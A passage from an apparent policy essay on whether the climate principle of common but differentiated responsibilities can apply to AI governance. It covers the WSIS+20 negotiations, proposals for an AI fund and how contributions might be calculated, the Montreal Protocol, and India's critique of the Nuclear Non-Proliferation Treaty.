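The phrase was already missing from the environment section of the first revision, the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Rev1* (2025), dated 7 November. The revision did meet some of the group's requests on AI. It asked the Secretary-General to set up a research programme focused on developing countries and a fellowship for government officials, and noted his report on ways to finance AI capacity-building. It also invited him to consider a task force on future financial mechanisms, which would report in 2026.

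Later drafts weakened several of these points. According to CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released*, on 3 December negotiators removed references to the AI financing report and to equitable access to critical minerals, and specified that the financial task force would have to work within existing resources. In the United Nations draft of 11 December, the task force had become internal, run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, with results due in 2027.

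Two days later, the fourth revision softened some of the verbs. Governments now "note" the compact's approaches to AI governance, whereas the previous draft had them "reaffirm" its approach. They also recall the Sevilla Commitment instead of welcoming it. CBDR does not appear in this revision. The table compares this revision with the group's edits.

| Subject | What the G77 proposed | United Nations draft of 13 December 2025 |
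|---|---|---|
| Principle | Reaffirm CBDR, in the environment section | No mention |
| Who should help | Developed countries, and developing countries able to do so | International partnerships, with no group of countries named |
| Finance | A UN digital fund, and steps towards a global fund on AI | An internal task force to assess gaps and make recommendations |
| Technology transfer | Concessional and preferential terms; for AI, mutually agreed terms | Mutually agreed terms |
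| Companies | Home states answer for companies' conduct abroad | A call on companies to respect human rights |
| Policy space | A sovereign right to set national digital rules | Recognition that societies will build digital systems to suit their own priorities |

Developing countries did gain something from the negotiations. The fourth revision encourages partnerships that widen access to open AI models, training data and compute, and it keeps the fellowship and the research programmes. It also recognises that without adequate "means of implementation", digitalisation may outpace some countries' ability to adapt. But it doesn't require anyone to supply those means, and it doesn't make any country's commitments depend on receiving them, whereas Article 4.7 of the climate convention does.

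The budget was also small. Before the vote, UN officials told the Assembly that the resolution would require about $1.4 million in new money, all of it to make the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting, permanent. The AI fellowship would have to rely on the UN's existing capacity.

### The explanations of 17 December

The UN General Assembly adopted its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) without a vote. Some delegations recorded their disagreements just before the decision and others, including the G77, just after it. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows that Iraq, speaking for the G77, regretted "the absence of an explicit mention" of common but differentiated responsibilities. The group said the omission weakened the document's development side and failed to account for "structural disparities in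 capacities and resources among countries".

This was a broader claim than the group had made in its autumn edits, which placed the principle beside data centres and electronic waste. By December it was calling CBDR "especially relevant to global digital transformations" as a whole. The grounds had also changed. Principle 7 refers both to countries' contributions to environmental damage and to the money and technology they have, while the December statement mentioned only unequal capacities and resources. Rich countries may find an argument based on capacity easier to accept, but it gives developing countries a weaker claim.

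India used nearly the same words and called the omission "a dangerous precedent that India will strongly oppose in future processes". It also complained that commitments on "predictable, concessional and additional financing", a phrase that recalls the climate convention's "new and additional" money, remained largely procedural. Of the governments that spoke in their own name that afternoon, India made the plainest case for the principle. Its statement covered digital cooperation in general. On AI, India welcomed the fellowship and asked for more capacity-building but linked neither to CBDR.

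India's worry about precedent makes sense because diplomats drafting UN texts prefer to copy language that governments have already accepted. The G77's marked-up draft, for example, gives a source for many of its insertions, often citing the exact paragraph. In the next negotiation, defending a phrase from the 2025 declaration is easier than introducing one that governments left out. The next opportunities are a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and another review of the summit in 2035, which the G77 had wanted in 2030.

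The United States did not include CBDR in its long list of objections. Its delegate opposed anything that might legitimise international governance of the internet, rejected references to the compact and the UN's scientific panel on AI, and dismissed the AI fellowship and research programme as "more bureaucracy". The United States also objected to "divisive social themes", among which it counted climate change and the right to development, and wanted innovation to proceed on voluntary and mutually agreed terms. A government with these views would almost certainly have resisted CBDR, a principle from a 1992 environmental declaration, but the statement does not show that the United States kept the phrase out.

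The European position is also clearer on funding than on CBDR. *WSIS+20* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, reports that the United States opposed new financial mechanisms, while the European Union and others preferred to coordinate and make better use of existing ones. On AI, the G77 sought firmer commitments on capacity-building and technology transfer, while the EU and others wanted the summit's framework to stay technology-neutral and follow the approach already agreed in the compact. Neither EU position addresses CBDR directly, and a government could hold both and still accept that richer countries have greater responsibilities.

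The G77 and several delegations, including India, Iran and Israel, complained that the last stage of the talks lacked transparency. The complaint is fair, but it does not explain what happened to CBDR, which had already been left out of the environment section five weeks before the final draft.

Not every developing country wanted a stronger text. Argentina, a G77 member, distanced itself from the compact and from the UN's development agenda, and rejected governance that limits sovereignty. Saudi Arabia and Iran objected to language on gender-based violence and sexual health, and Nigeria said it would interpret such language in line with its own laws and norms. Iran also argued that the compact did not turn development aims into concrete commitments. The G77's statement on CBDR was a negotiated common position, and its members probably differ in how much they would give up for the principle.

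### Civil society takes the principle to AI

The Global Digital Justice Forum went further in May 2026, when it called CBDR a "ground norm" in a submission on AI governance. The term recalls the jurist Hans Kelsen's *Grundnorm*, the basic norm from which every other rule in a legal system gets its validity. On that reading, CBDR would be the starting point for AI rules, and negotiators would have to justify finance, safety duties and technology transfer by reference to it. The forum made its case again in July in a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, another civil society coalition.

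The Global Digital Justice Forum was more cautious in describing its session at the WSIS Forum in Geneva on 9 July, which it presented as a response to the G77's regret of the previous December. The description says that CBDR "may just be an analogy" in digital cooperation, but that "today's analogy is tomorrow's constitutionalism". The two positions are compatible if "ground norm" is an aim and "analogy" describes the present state of the law. The forum also pointed out that developing countries have already argued for CBDR outside climate policy, in biodiversity and development finance.

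The forum argued that AI is a common concern because its supply chains cross borders and its effects could reach everyone, and that responsibilities should differ because developing countries have not been able to take part in digital technology, or benefit from it, on equal terms. The Rio version of the principle gives rich countries more responsibility partly because they did more damage, whereas the forum's version does so because other countries were left out. This difference affects how well the principle suits AI, and a country could accept the forum's argument without accepting the one made at Rio.

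The organisers' questions to the panel also suggest that the campaign was at an early stage. They asked what the principle would mean in digital cooperation, whether a few specific issues could serve as starting points in a divided world, and which existing institutions could build support. The panel included a Brazilian trade diplomat, researchers and campaigners from South Africa, and a programme officer from the South Centre, a Geneva policy institute run by developing countries' governments. The diplomat's participation shows some official interest from Brazil but does not commit its government to the principle.

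The forum objects that governments too often treat AI as a "means of implementation" issue, which is a serious criticism of the UN's handling of the subject. When delegates focus on helping poorer countries use AI, they stop discussing who controls the technology, who profits from it and who should pay when it does harm. A country could receive every fellowship in the WSIS+20 text and still have no influence over the companies whose systems its government buys.

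IT for Change, an Indian organisation whose deputy director, Nandini Chami, moderated the July session, had suggested a wider agenda to the General Assembly in December 2025. Its speaker proposed levies on technology companies to pay for digital infrastructure, respect for every country's right to tax cross-border digital services, an "international AI constitution" and a global body to assess new technologies. The speaker described a worker in India who folds towels hundreds of times a day with a camera on their head, producing training data for an AI system that will never solve problems in the worker's own life. This example supports a claim to payment for something taken, which is stronger than a claim to assistance.

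The forum's objection also applies to the G77, since the group asks for finance, technology transfer and capacity-building. It applies less well to the group's WSIS+20 edits, which included the proposal on companies' home states. That proposal was dropped, but the fellowship remained. Governments that want to avoid an argument about power may find it easy to offer training.

The South Centre shares the forum's view that developing countries need rules as well as money, but it treats the Global Digital Compact as a useful advance they can build on. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2025) calls the agreement a "breakthrough moment in global digital and AI governance" and finds the need for regulation particularly acute in AI. It also discusses workers who may lose out as digitalisation spreads.

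### Demands without the name

The G77's own statements on AI differ from the forum's. On 8 May 2026, and again at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July, the group asked for finance, technology transfer and policy space without using the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities". It has also said that global discussions on AI governance must come with adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". Here the group divides countries much as the climate convention does, but it does not mention the principle behind the division.

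The group had complained about the missing phrase only months earlier, so it had almost certainly not forgotten it. The omission may mean little, since a speech of a few minutes has to leave things out. But the group also had reasons to be careful about using the phrase.

The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR) provokes opposition that individual requests may not. A donor can agree to pay for a training centre without discussing whether it has a historical responsibility. If it has to accept CBDR first, its lawyers will ask what else it might owe, and a government that objects to climate language will probably refuse. A diplomat who wants the training centre can ask for it now and raise the principle later.

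China's place in the group is a further difficulty. China had no Kyoto target, but it is home to several of the world's leading AI developers, so a principle that assigned AI duties by capacity or by contribution to risk would give it some of the heaviest duties. China evidently contributed to the group's WSIS+20 edits, one of which borrows "AI Plus", the name of a Chinese government programme. Asking developed countries for help avoids the question of China's own duties. The group raises that question when it refers to developing countries "in a position to do so", but it only encourages them to act.

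The word "common" may also deter some governments from invoking CBDR. The principle gives every state some responsibility, as the climate convention did when it required inventories and reports even from the poorest countries. A government with little AI industry might not want to accept duties to inspect models, report incidents or restrict what its companies do before it has decided on its own rules. It can ask for money and policy space without committing to any of these duties.

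When countries leave the name out, their separate requests are easy to grant in a weakened form, as the group found when its proposed fund became an internal task force. The recipients then have no agreed principle by which to call the result inadequate. But developed countries accepted CBDR in 1992 and were still two years late with the $100 billion, so a principle alone does not produce money on time. A poor country's finance ministry would probably prefer a specified sum with a deadline to the phrase, while its diplomats, who expect to negotiate about AI for decades, may accept some immediate delay to get the phrase.

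UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) has proposed a way for governments to borrow from climate policy without settling this. Its AI hub would be modelled on the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which serves developing countries under the climate convention. A country that wants help with flood forecasting or efficient cooling, for example, sends the centre a request through its designated office. The centre helps design the work, and an organisation from its network carries it out. An AI version could advise a health ministry on buying a diagnostic system, or help a regulator write tests for one.

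The climate centre exists because rich countries promised in a treaty to support technology transfer. Governments could create an AI hub without such a promise, which makes the proposal easier to agree on. But a hub that depended on voluntary contributions would shrink whenever donors lost interest. It would also mainly supply advice, which would not be enough for a country that lacks compute or cannot get a licence to import advanced chips.

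## Does the climate principle fit the risks of AI?

The climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) fits AI well where it concerns ability to pay. Countries differ enormously in what they can afford, so it is reasonable for richer ones to pay more towards training, testing and compute. The argument from past contribution fits less well, because the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable systems that exist now. Exemptions like those in the Kyoto Protocol would do little harm if they covered only countries without advanced AI developers, but they could do a lot of harm if they covered China.

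### Carbon from data centres

AI also contributes to climate change directly, and the principle applies to its emissions without any analogy. Data centres use electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and the climate treaties already divide responsibility for the resulting carbon dioxide. In 2022 Ray proposed overhauling CBDR for this purpose. The United States then had 39.5 per cent of the "availability zones" (separate clusters of data centres) of four big cloud companies. Even in the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region, most data centres were in rich economies such as Japan and Singapore. Operators published so little about their energy use that estimates of their emissions varied widely. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on major AI companies to reveal their environmental footprint and run on renewable energy by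 2030.

National inventories count emissions where they occur. If an American company trains a model in Malaysia, the power station's emissions go into Malaysia's inventory, while most of the profit goes to the United States. Ray warned developing countries about new forms of "emissions dumping". A host country could reasonably ask the company, or the company's home state, to pay for clean power. But a claim for payment on these grounds covers only carbon, and most of the AI debate is about other dangers, such as cyberattacks and systems that escape human control.

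### What could stand in for past emissions?

Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a country's past emissions are a good guide to its share of present warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives a simple approximation:

warming from carbon dioxide ≈ 0.45°C × cumulative emissions in trillions of tonnes

A country that has emitted 400 billion tonnes since it industrialised has therefore added about 0.18°C, and emissions from a power station that closed in 1950 still account for some of that warming. Governments argue about the starting date and about whether to include cleared forests, but once they agree on these, anyone can calculate a country's contribution.

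AI has no equivalent to the past emissions that still warm the planet. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. Far stronger models are now free to download, and deleting every copy of GPT-2 would barely change the danger from AI. That danger depends on how capable today's best systems are, how well their developers control them and who else can get hold of them.

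Supporters of the analogy can reply that early AI work also has lasting effects. Today's models depend on published research, chip factories and trained engineers, and a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Early developers may also have started a race that others felt they had to join. These effects are real, but nobody has a common unit for measuring them. Much of the research was also public, and developers in China, France and elsewhere built on it.

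The contribution argument works better when applied to current activity than to past activity. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the most capable models, so the danger has even fewer sources than carbon emissions have. This supports requiring them and their governments to test models, protect them from theft and pay for oversight, and it supports liability when a system does harm. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica (2026). Investigators might trace such an attack to one company's model more easily than they could trace a flood to one country's power stations, though probably not if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private server. Either way, the bank's claim would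 depend on a particular loss, so Barbados would have no claim before that loss happened.

Many critics look for an equivalent of climate debt in what AI companies have taken from developing countries. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a South Centre paper, warns that these countries could be locked into a dependent role, supplying data and cheap labour while the financial returns go elsewhere. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) notes that some scholars call this "digital colonialism" or "digital extractivism". Data, labour, minerals and market gains could each replace past emissions as the basis for a debt, but they lead to different claims.

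Data is the most popular candidate, but an awkward one. English accounts for more than two fifths of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, so a payment by volume would go largely to rich countries. Poor countries have a stronger claim to payment for data that companies deliberately collect there, such as recordings of speech or of people at work. Even then, a voluntary scheme may raise very little. The Cali Fund, which governments agreed to create at a UN biodiversity conference in 2024, asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of turnover. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

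Labour gives a clearer claim, but it belongs to workers, not states. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Better wages and medical care would answer that complaint, but a payment to the Kenyan treasury might not. Minerals are different because the exporting country is already paid for its copper or cobalt. It may have good reason to complain that the price is too low or the mine too dirty, but those complaints also apply to minerals for electric cars.

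Market gains are perhaps the best substitute, because they are large and uneven. Effoduh and colleagues cite a projection in which developing countries other than China, with about two thirds of the world's people, receive about $1.7 trillion, or 11 per cent, of the $15.7 trillion that AI might add to the world economy by 2030. An opponent will say that a country is not wronged merely because others gained more. The best answer is that the gains depend partly on patents, trade rules and technical standards that governments wrote, and poorer governments had little say in them.

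Data, labour, minerals and gains can justify compensation or benefit-sharing, but none of them rises with the danger an AI system poses. A company could pay its data workers well, buy only responsibly sourced copper and still build a model recklessly, while a company that is very careful about safety might underpay everyone. The duty to reduce risk therefore has to rest on who controls dangerous systems now.

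Spending on languages is an exception, because it can serve both purposes. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found large gaps in how well models perform in underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. If a developer paid native speakers to build tests in Yoruba or Haitian Creole, the speakers would share in the proceeds of AI and the model would become harder to misuse.

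### Who pays, and by which measure?

Capacity is a stronger ground for unequal duties than past contribution, because it needs no history of harm and the differences in capacity are obvious. The legal basis for such duties is weaker. Effoduh and colleagues argue that closing the gap in AI is "not a matter of charity" but a duty of international cooperation under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty. The covenant calls for international cooperation, and its Article 15 gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. But it doesn't specify how much any country must contribute, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

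Governments that accept the capacity argument still have to choose a measure. Suppose the United States, China, the European Union and India agree to finance a $1 billion fund for AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. Each pays according to its share of some total:

bill = $1 billion × the payer's share ÷ the four payers' combined share

One possible measure is each country's share of AI compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15 per cent. The example assumes 5 per cent for the EU and 1 per cent for India. Another is the scale by which the UN divides its regular budget. For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent, China 20 per cent, the EU's members together about 22 per cent and India about 1.1 per cent. A third is AI companies' revenue,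 credited to the country where each company is based. Nobody publishes comparable figures for that, so the example assumes 85 per cent for the United States, 12 per cent for China, 2 per cent for the EU and 1 per cent for India.

| Payer | By AI compute | By UN budget scale | By AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $781 million | $338 million | $850 million |
| China | $156 million | $307 million | $120 million |
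| European Union | $52 million | $338 million | $20 million |
| India | $10 million | $17 million | $10 million |

The EU's bill is about seventeen times larger under the UN scale than under the revenue measure, because Europe is rich but has few large AI companies. The American bill is smaller under the UN scale. Each government can therefore support the principle of paying by capacity and still argue for the measure that costs it least.

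The measures also reflect different reasons for paying. The UN scale measures general ability to pay, since it follows national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries and a ceiling of 22 per cent. Compute is a rough proxy for the ability to build dangerous systems. Revenue shows who has gained, although the result depends on which country is credited with it. If the four credited revenue to the customer's country instead, and European customers accounted for a quarter of it, the EU would owe $250 million.

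A compute measure would also penalise countries that are trying to catch up. If India raised its share from 1 to 5 per cent while the others stayed where they were, its bill would rise from $10 million to $50 million. India might accept the increase as a consequence of its success, or it might point out that its income per person had hardly changed.

### When does a country stop counting as developing?

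If only developed countries paid, the United States and the EU would divide the fund by the UN scale and owe $500 million each, while China and India would owe nothing. If China also had to pay as a developed country and India stayed exempt, China would owe about $313 million and the United States and the EU about $344 million each. China's status as a developing country therefore saves it about $313 million and costs the other two about $156 million each, which gives diplomats reason to fight over that status.

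China argues that its people are still much poorer than Americans or Europeans. Its income per person in 2024 was about a sixth of the American figure and just under the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country. The opposing argument is that China has the second-largest economy and several of the world's leading AI developers. Both are accurate, since the first describes the average citizen and the second describes the state. Average income seems the fairer test for a fund that pays for schools, but it hardly matters for a duty to keep advanced AI under control.

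China has tried to keep the label of developing country while giving up some of the advantages that come with it. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China would not seek new special treatment in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, but Chinese officials added that it remained a developing country. China also prefers to help other developing countries as a partner, without accepting an obligation to do so. Global Issues reports that China is among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. American politicians tend to reject the label for China. In March 2023 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill that would have had American diplomats oppose it.

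A formula can avoid some of this argument. The UN recalculates members' shares of its budget every three years, and China's share has risen from about 1 per cent in 2000 to 20 per cent now, although China still calls itself a developing country. The climate convention's lists, by contrast, can change only with the consent of the country concerned. A fund that used a similar formula could raise a country's payments as its economy grew, without asking its government to declare the country rich.

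### The UN's proposed fund

The UN has sorted countries by their AI capacity, but only to decide who should receive help. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by Guterres to the General Assembly, describes five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable internet and electricity, little expertise and usually no national AI strategy. Those in tier 4 train large models and have substantial compute of their own, a description that plainly fits China. The report proposes that a Global Fund for AI start with tiers 0 and 1, where private investors see little chance of a return.

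The fund would need an initial $1–3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries reach what the report calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some compute, usable data, trained people, models they can adapt and a national strategy. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core money according to "their capacity to contribute", which is the capacity half of CBDR, though the report doesn't use that term. However, all contributions would be voluntary, and the report has no formula for calculating a country's capacity.

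Guterres also listed less conventional sources:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions.
- Donors could make binding pledges over many years, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money early. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has raised money this way with pledges lasting 10 to 20 years.
- Creditors could cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.
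- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants.

Customers would barely notice the platform donation, but it would have to cover a very large volume of transactions. To raise $3 billion at 0.05 per cent, companies would have to include $6 trillion of transactions, roughly the value of all online retail sales in the world in a year. At 0.01 per cent, they would have to include $30 trillion. The report points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and other participating governments made that charge compulsory, while the proposed AI contribution would be voluntary, which makes it closer to the Cali Fund.

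At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). This is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, of which there are a few. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. In late November, weeks before the end of his term, the fund was still a proposal, and the UN's accounts of his speeches in those months mention no pledges to it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Bridgetown summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more, and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

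Supporters of an AI fund had hoped to avoid the delays of climate finance. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist on the UN advisory body that recommended the fund in 2024, warned that without early action the world could repeat the course it had taken on climate change, according to *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*. Two years later, the AI fund has a target sum but no deadline and no group of countries responsible for meeting it, whereas the $100 billion climate goal had both.

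Other money may arrive sooner. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion" initiative in February 2026 and met in October to start putting it into practice (UNDP, 2026). The bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, has proposed a separate $10 billion fund for Africa (Whitehead, 2026). These plans are much larger than the UN's $3 billion, but they deserve some caution. Guterres's 2025 report found that several earlier announcements, including plans for a $60 billion African fund, were still preliminary, often with no clear source of money. It also counted 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa that the recent announcements might not reach.

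### What would exemptions do?

The Kyoto Protocol gave developing countries no emissions targets. Whether an AI agreement could similarly exempt them depends on how countries' efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished several kinds of global problem. For some, the result depends on the total effort, regardless of who supplies it. Climate change is the standard example. For others, the weakest participant determines the result. Smallpox could have spread again from the last country where it survived, so eradication had to succeed everywhere, including Somalia, where the last natural case appeared in 1977.

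Suppose a climate treaty exempts countries that produce 10 per cent of emissions, and all other countries cut theirs by half. Total emissions fall by 45 per cent instead of 50. The other countries can make up the difference by cutting about 56 per cent, which is more expensive but possible.

Now suppose an AI treaty exempts five developers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster:

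chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent

Even if every other developer reduced its risk to zero, the 4.9 per cent would remain, because no developer can go below zero to offset the risk from the five. If the 1 per cent is an annual figure, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is about 39 per cent.

When probabilities are small, the risks from separate developers nearly add up, as emissions do (five risks of 1 per cent make about 5 per cent), so the example is not a pure case of the weakest participant deciding the outcome. It differs from climate because others cannot offset the exempt group's risk, and because a single failure might be enough. The risks may also not be independent. If all five developers copy the same faulty method, they might fail together or not at all, and the combined risk could be closer to 1 per cent.

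Exempting a country matters only if it has developers of this kind or might soon attract them. Most developing countries have none, so a treaty could exempt a hundred of them with little loss of safety at first, whereas exempting China alone could greatly reduce safety. The larger exemption would also become riskier over time, because a company that disliked the rules could rent a data centre in an exempt country, and because open-weight models give many more developers capabilities that were recently at the frontier.

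Barrett also described problems that a single best effort can solve, such as deflecting an asteroid. Some AI safety research is like this, because one laboratory that finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model can publish it for everyone. Excusing poor countries from paying for such research would make no one less safe, so CBDR fits it very well.

### The Montreal Protocol

Defenders of CBDR can fairly reply to the argument about exemptions that countries can have lighter duties without being exempt. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries more time and money, but required them to complete the same phase-out.

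The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Only developed countries have to contribute, and their shares are based on the UN budget scale. Developed and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The treaty also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this help, much as Article 4.7 of the climate convention does.

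Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries had to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by around 2066. Developed countries have paid more than $4 billion into the protocol's Multilateral Fund, and in 2023 the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million for the next three years.

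The protocol also distinguished among developing countries. In 2016, the parties added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. They set a freeze in 2024 for China and most other developing countries, and in 2028 for India, Pakistan and several Gulf states. China kept its status as a developing country but accepted earlier limits than India.

Pressure, as well as money, helped bring countries into the ozone treaty. The treaty banned parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested something similar for AI in a message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they get access to markets. A trade ban is harsher when poor countries have not shaped the rules, and the ozone treaty might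 have looked much less fair without the fund.

AI differs from CFCs in ways that limit the comparison. Chemical companies could make substitutes that kept a refrigerator just as cold, and scientists could check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Researchers later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. No instrument can detect a secret training run from the air. A ten-year delay would also be far too long for a frontier developer, since the design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. An AI treaty could give a health ministry years to set up an inspection office, but it would have to apply its rules on the most dangerous models everywhere from the start.

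### Companies, and the demand for more AI

Governments negotiated the climate treaties, and many of them own power companies or can tax fuel, but the most capable AI belongs to private companies. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". If the United States paid into an AI fund, American taxpayers would pay while AI companies kept their gains. A government might also know less about the technology than the company it was supposed to supervise.

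This objection is weaker than it looks, because private companies also make most of the world's cars and produce much of its oil. A state can license, tax or sue a company on its territory, and a treaty can require it to do so. A 1992 agreement on oil spills goes further, requiring companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year to pay directly into an international compensation fund. Governments could charge AI developers above a certain size in the same way, and a Chinese company would then owe as much as an American one with the same compute, whatever China's status. However, the United States never joined the oil fund and set up its own. Mottley has suggested protecting small states in a different way, by making the right to switch a system off "a condition of the sale". That might work for a country with enough customers to matter to the seller.

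AI also differs from carbon dioxide in that developing countries want more access to it. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, the G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the meeting's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. It asked governments to put the Secretary-General's "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation, so it accepted, at least for now, that payment would be voluntary.

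Poor countries do ask for more energy, however, and energy is the better comparison. They accepted climate policy on the understanding that their economies could keep growing, first with fossil fuels and later with cleaner sources. But the world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if warming is to stay below a given level, so when a rich country emits a tonne less, a poor country can emit a tonne more. Slowing frontier AI in California, by contrast, does not by itself bring any AI to Malawi. It might make some chips cheaper for a while, but it could also delay a medicine or a translation tool that Malawians would have used.

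Clean energy has a partial counterpart in AI. The UN panel found that systems designed for particular tasks in health and agriculture had brought documented benefits, and that developing frontier models was not the only route to AI capacity. A clinic that needs help reading X-rays can use a small system that poses little danger to anyone outside it. The conflict is sharper when the same ability is both useful and dangerous. A model that can help a hospital find security flaws in its computers can also help criminals find them. A country with few security experts of its own may need that model more than a rich country does.

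## Why do some commentators compare control of AI to the nuclear treaty?

Commentators who compare AI rules with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mostly fear that a few countries will use safety as a reason to keep the most capable AI for themselves. Many who cite the treaty are Indian, and they draw on a dispute that predates it. Other writers in the Global South recommend the NPT as a model for AI, though some admit that it was unfair.

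### India's case against the treaty

India wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but on equal terms. It called for an end to nuclear tests in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory non-proliferation treaty in 1965. That November the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India took this to mean that the nuclear states would stop making weapons when the others renounced them. The United States and the Soviet Union worked towards a text that required no such halt, and by 1967 India's delegate at the Geneva talks, V. C. Trivedi, was speaking of apartheid.

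China made the issue urgent for India, which it had defeated in a border war in 1962. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, early enough to meet the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state although it took no part in the negotiations and did not join until 1992. The cut-off applied regardless of whether a state had attacked a neighbour or helped others build a bomb. India refused to sign in 1968. It would have had to renounce nuclear weapons for good, and it had failed to get the existing nuclear powers to guarantee its protection.

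The best-known statement of India's case came thirty years later, after the country exploded five nuclear devices in May 1998. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), which Jaswant Singh wrote for the American journal Foreign Affairs while he was an adviser to the prime minister, started from the premise that every state's security interests are equally legitimate. Singh asked why deterrence would not work in India if Western governments believed it kept them safe. He argued that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 had made the inequality permanent, and that India could have lived without an open arsenal if the world had not formally legitimised nuclear weapons.

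Singh used the word "apartheid" to describe unequal protection by nuclear weapons as well as unequal ownership of them. He wrote that the weapons of an ally or partner protected most of Europe, the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australia, leaving only Africa and southern Asia without such protection. He also argued that India had broken no treaty, while China had passed nuclear technology to Pakistan without penalty.

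The contrast is less clear than Singh suggested. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Singh's remedies raise a bigger problem. He proposed either global disarmament or equal security for all, and India acted on the second. If every state that felt threatened built a bomb, the world would be much more dangerous, even though the same rules would apply to all.

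Some South Asians rejected the argument at the time. A critic in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, wrote that the nuclear threat to India had decreased before the tests, and mocked the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus on security but also to a public "thirst for international recognition". These points count against India's decision to test but don't make the 1967 cut-off any fairer.

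### Complaints from inside the treaty

Developing countries that joined the NPT accepted unequal rules on the understanding that the inequality would end, and they generally object that the five nuclear-weapon states treat it as permanent.

In 1967 Mexico proposed wording that helped produce the disarmament pledge in Article VI of the treaty. Brazil called the treaty discriminatory for three decades before joining in 1998, and in its 2008 defence strategy it refused to accept further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt's main complaint is that Israel never joined. In 2013 Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting in Geneva because a promised conference on a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons had not taken place.

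At the end of the failed 2015 review conference, South Africa's delegate, Abdul Minty, compared the treaty to minority rule under apartheid. South Africa's complaint is perhaps the hardest to dismiss, because it had given up its own nuclear weapons, whereas Singh was defending a new arsenal.

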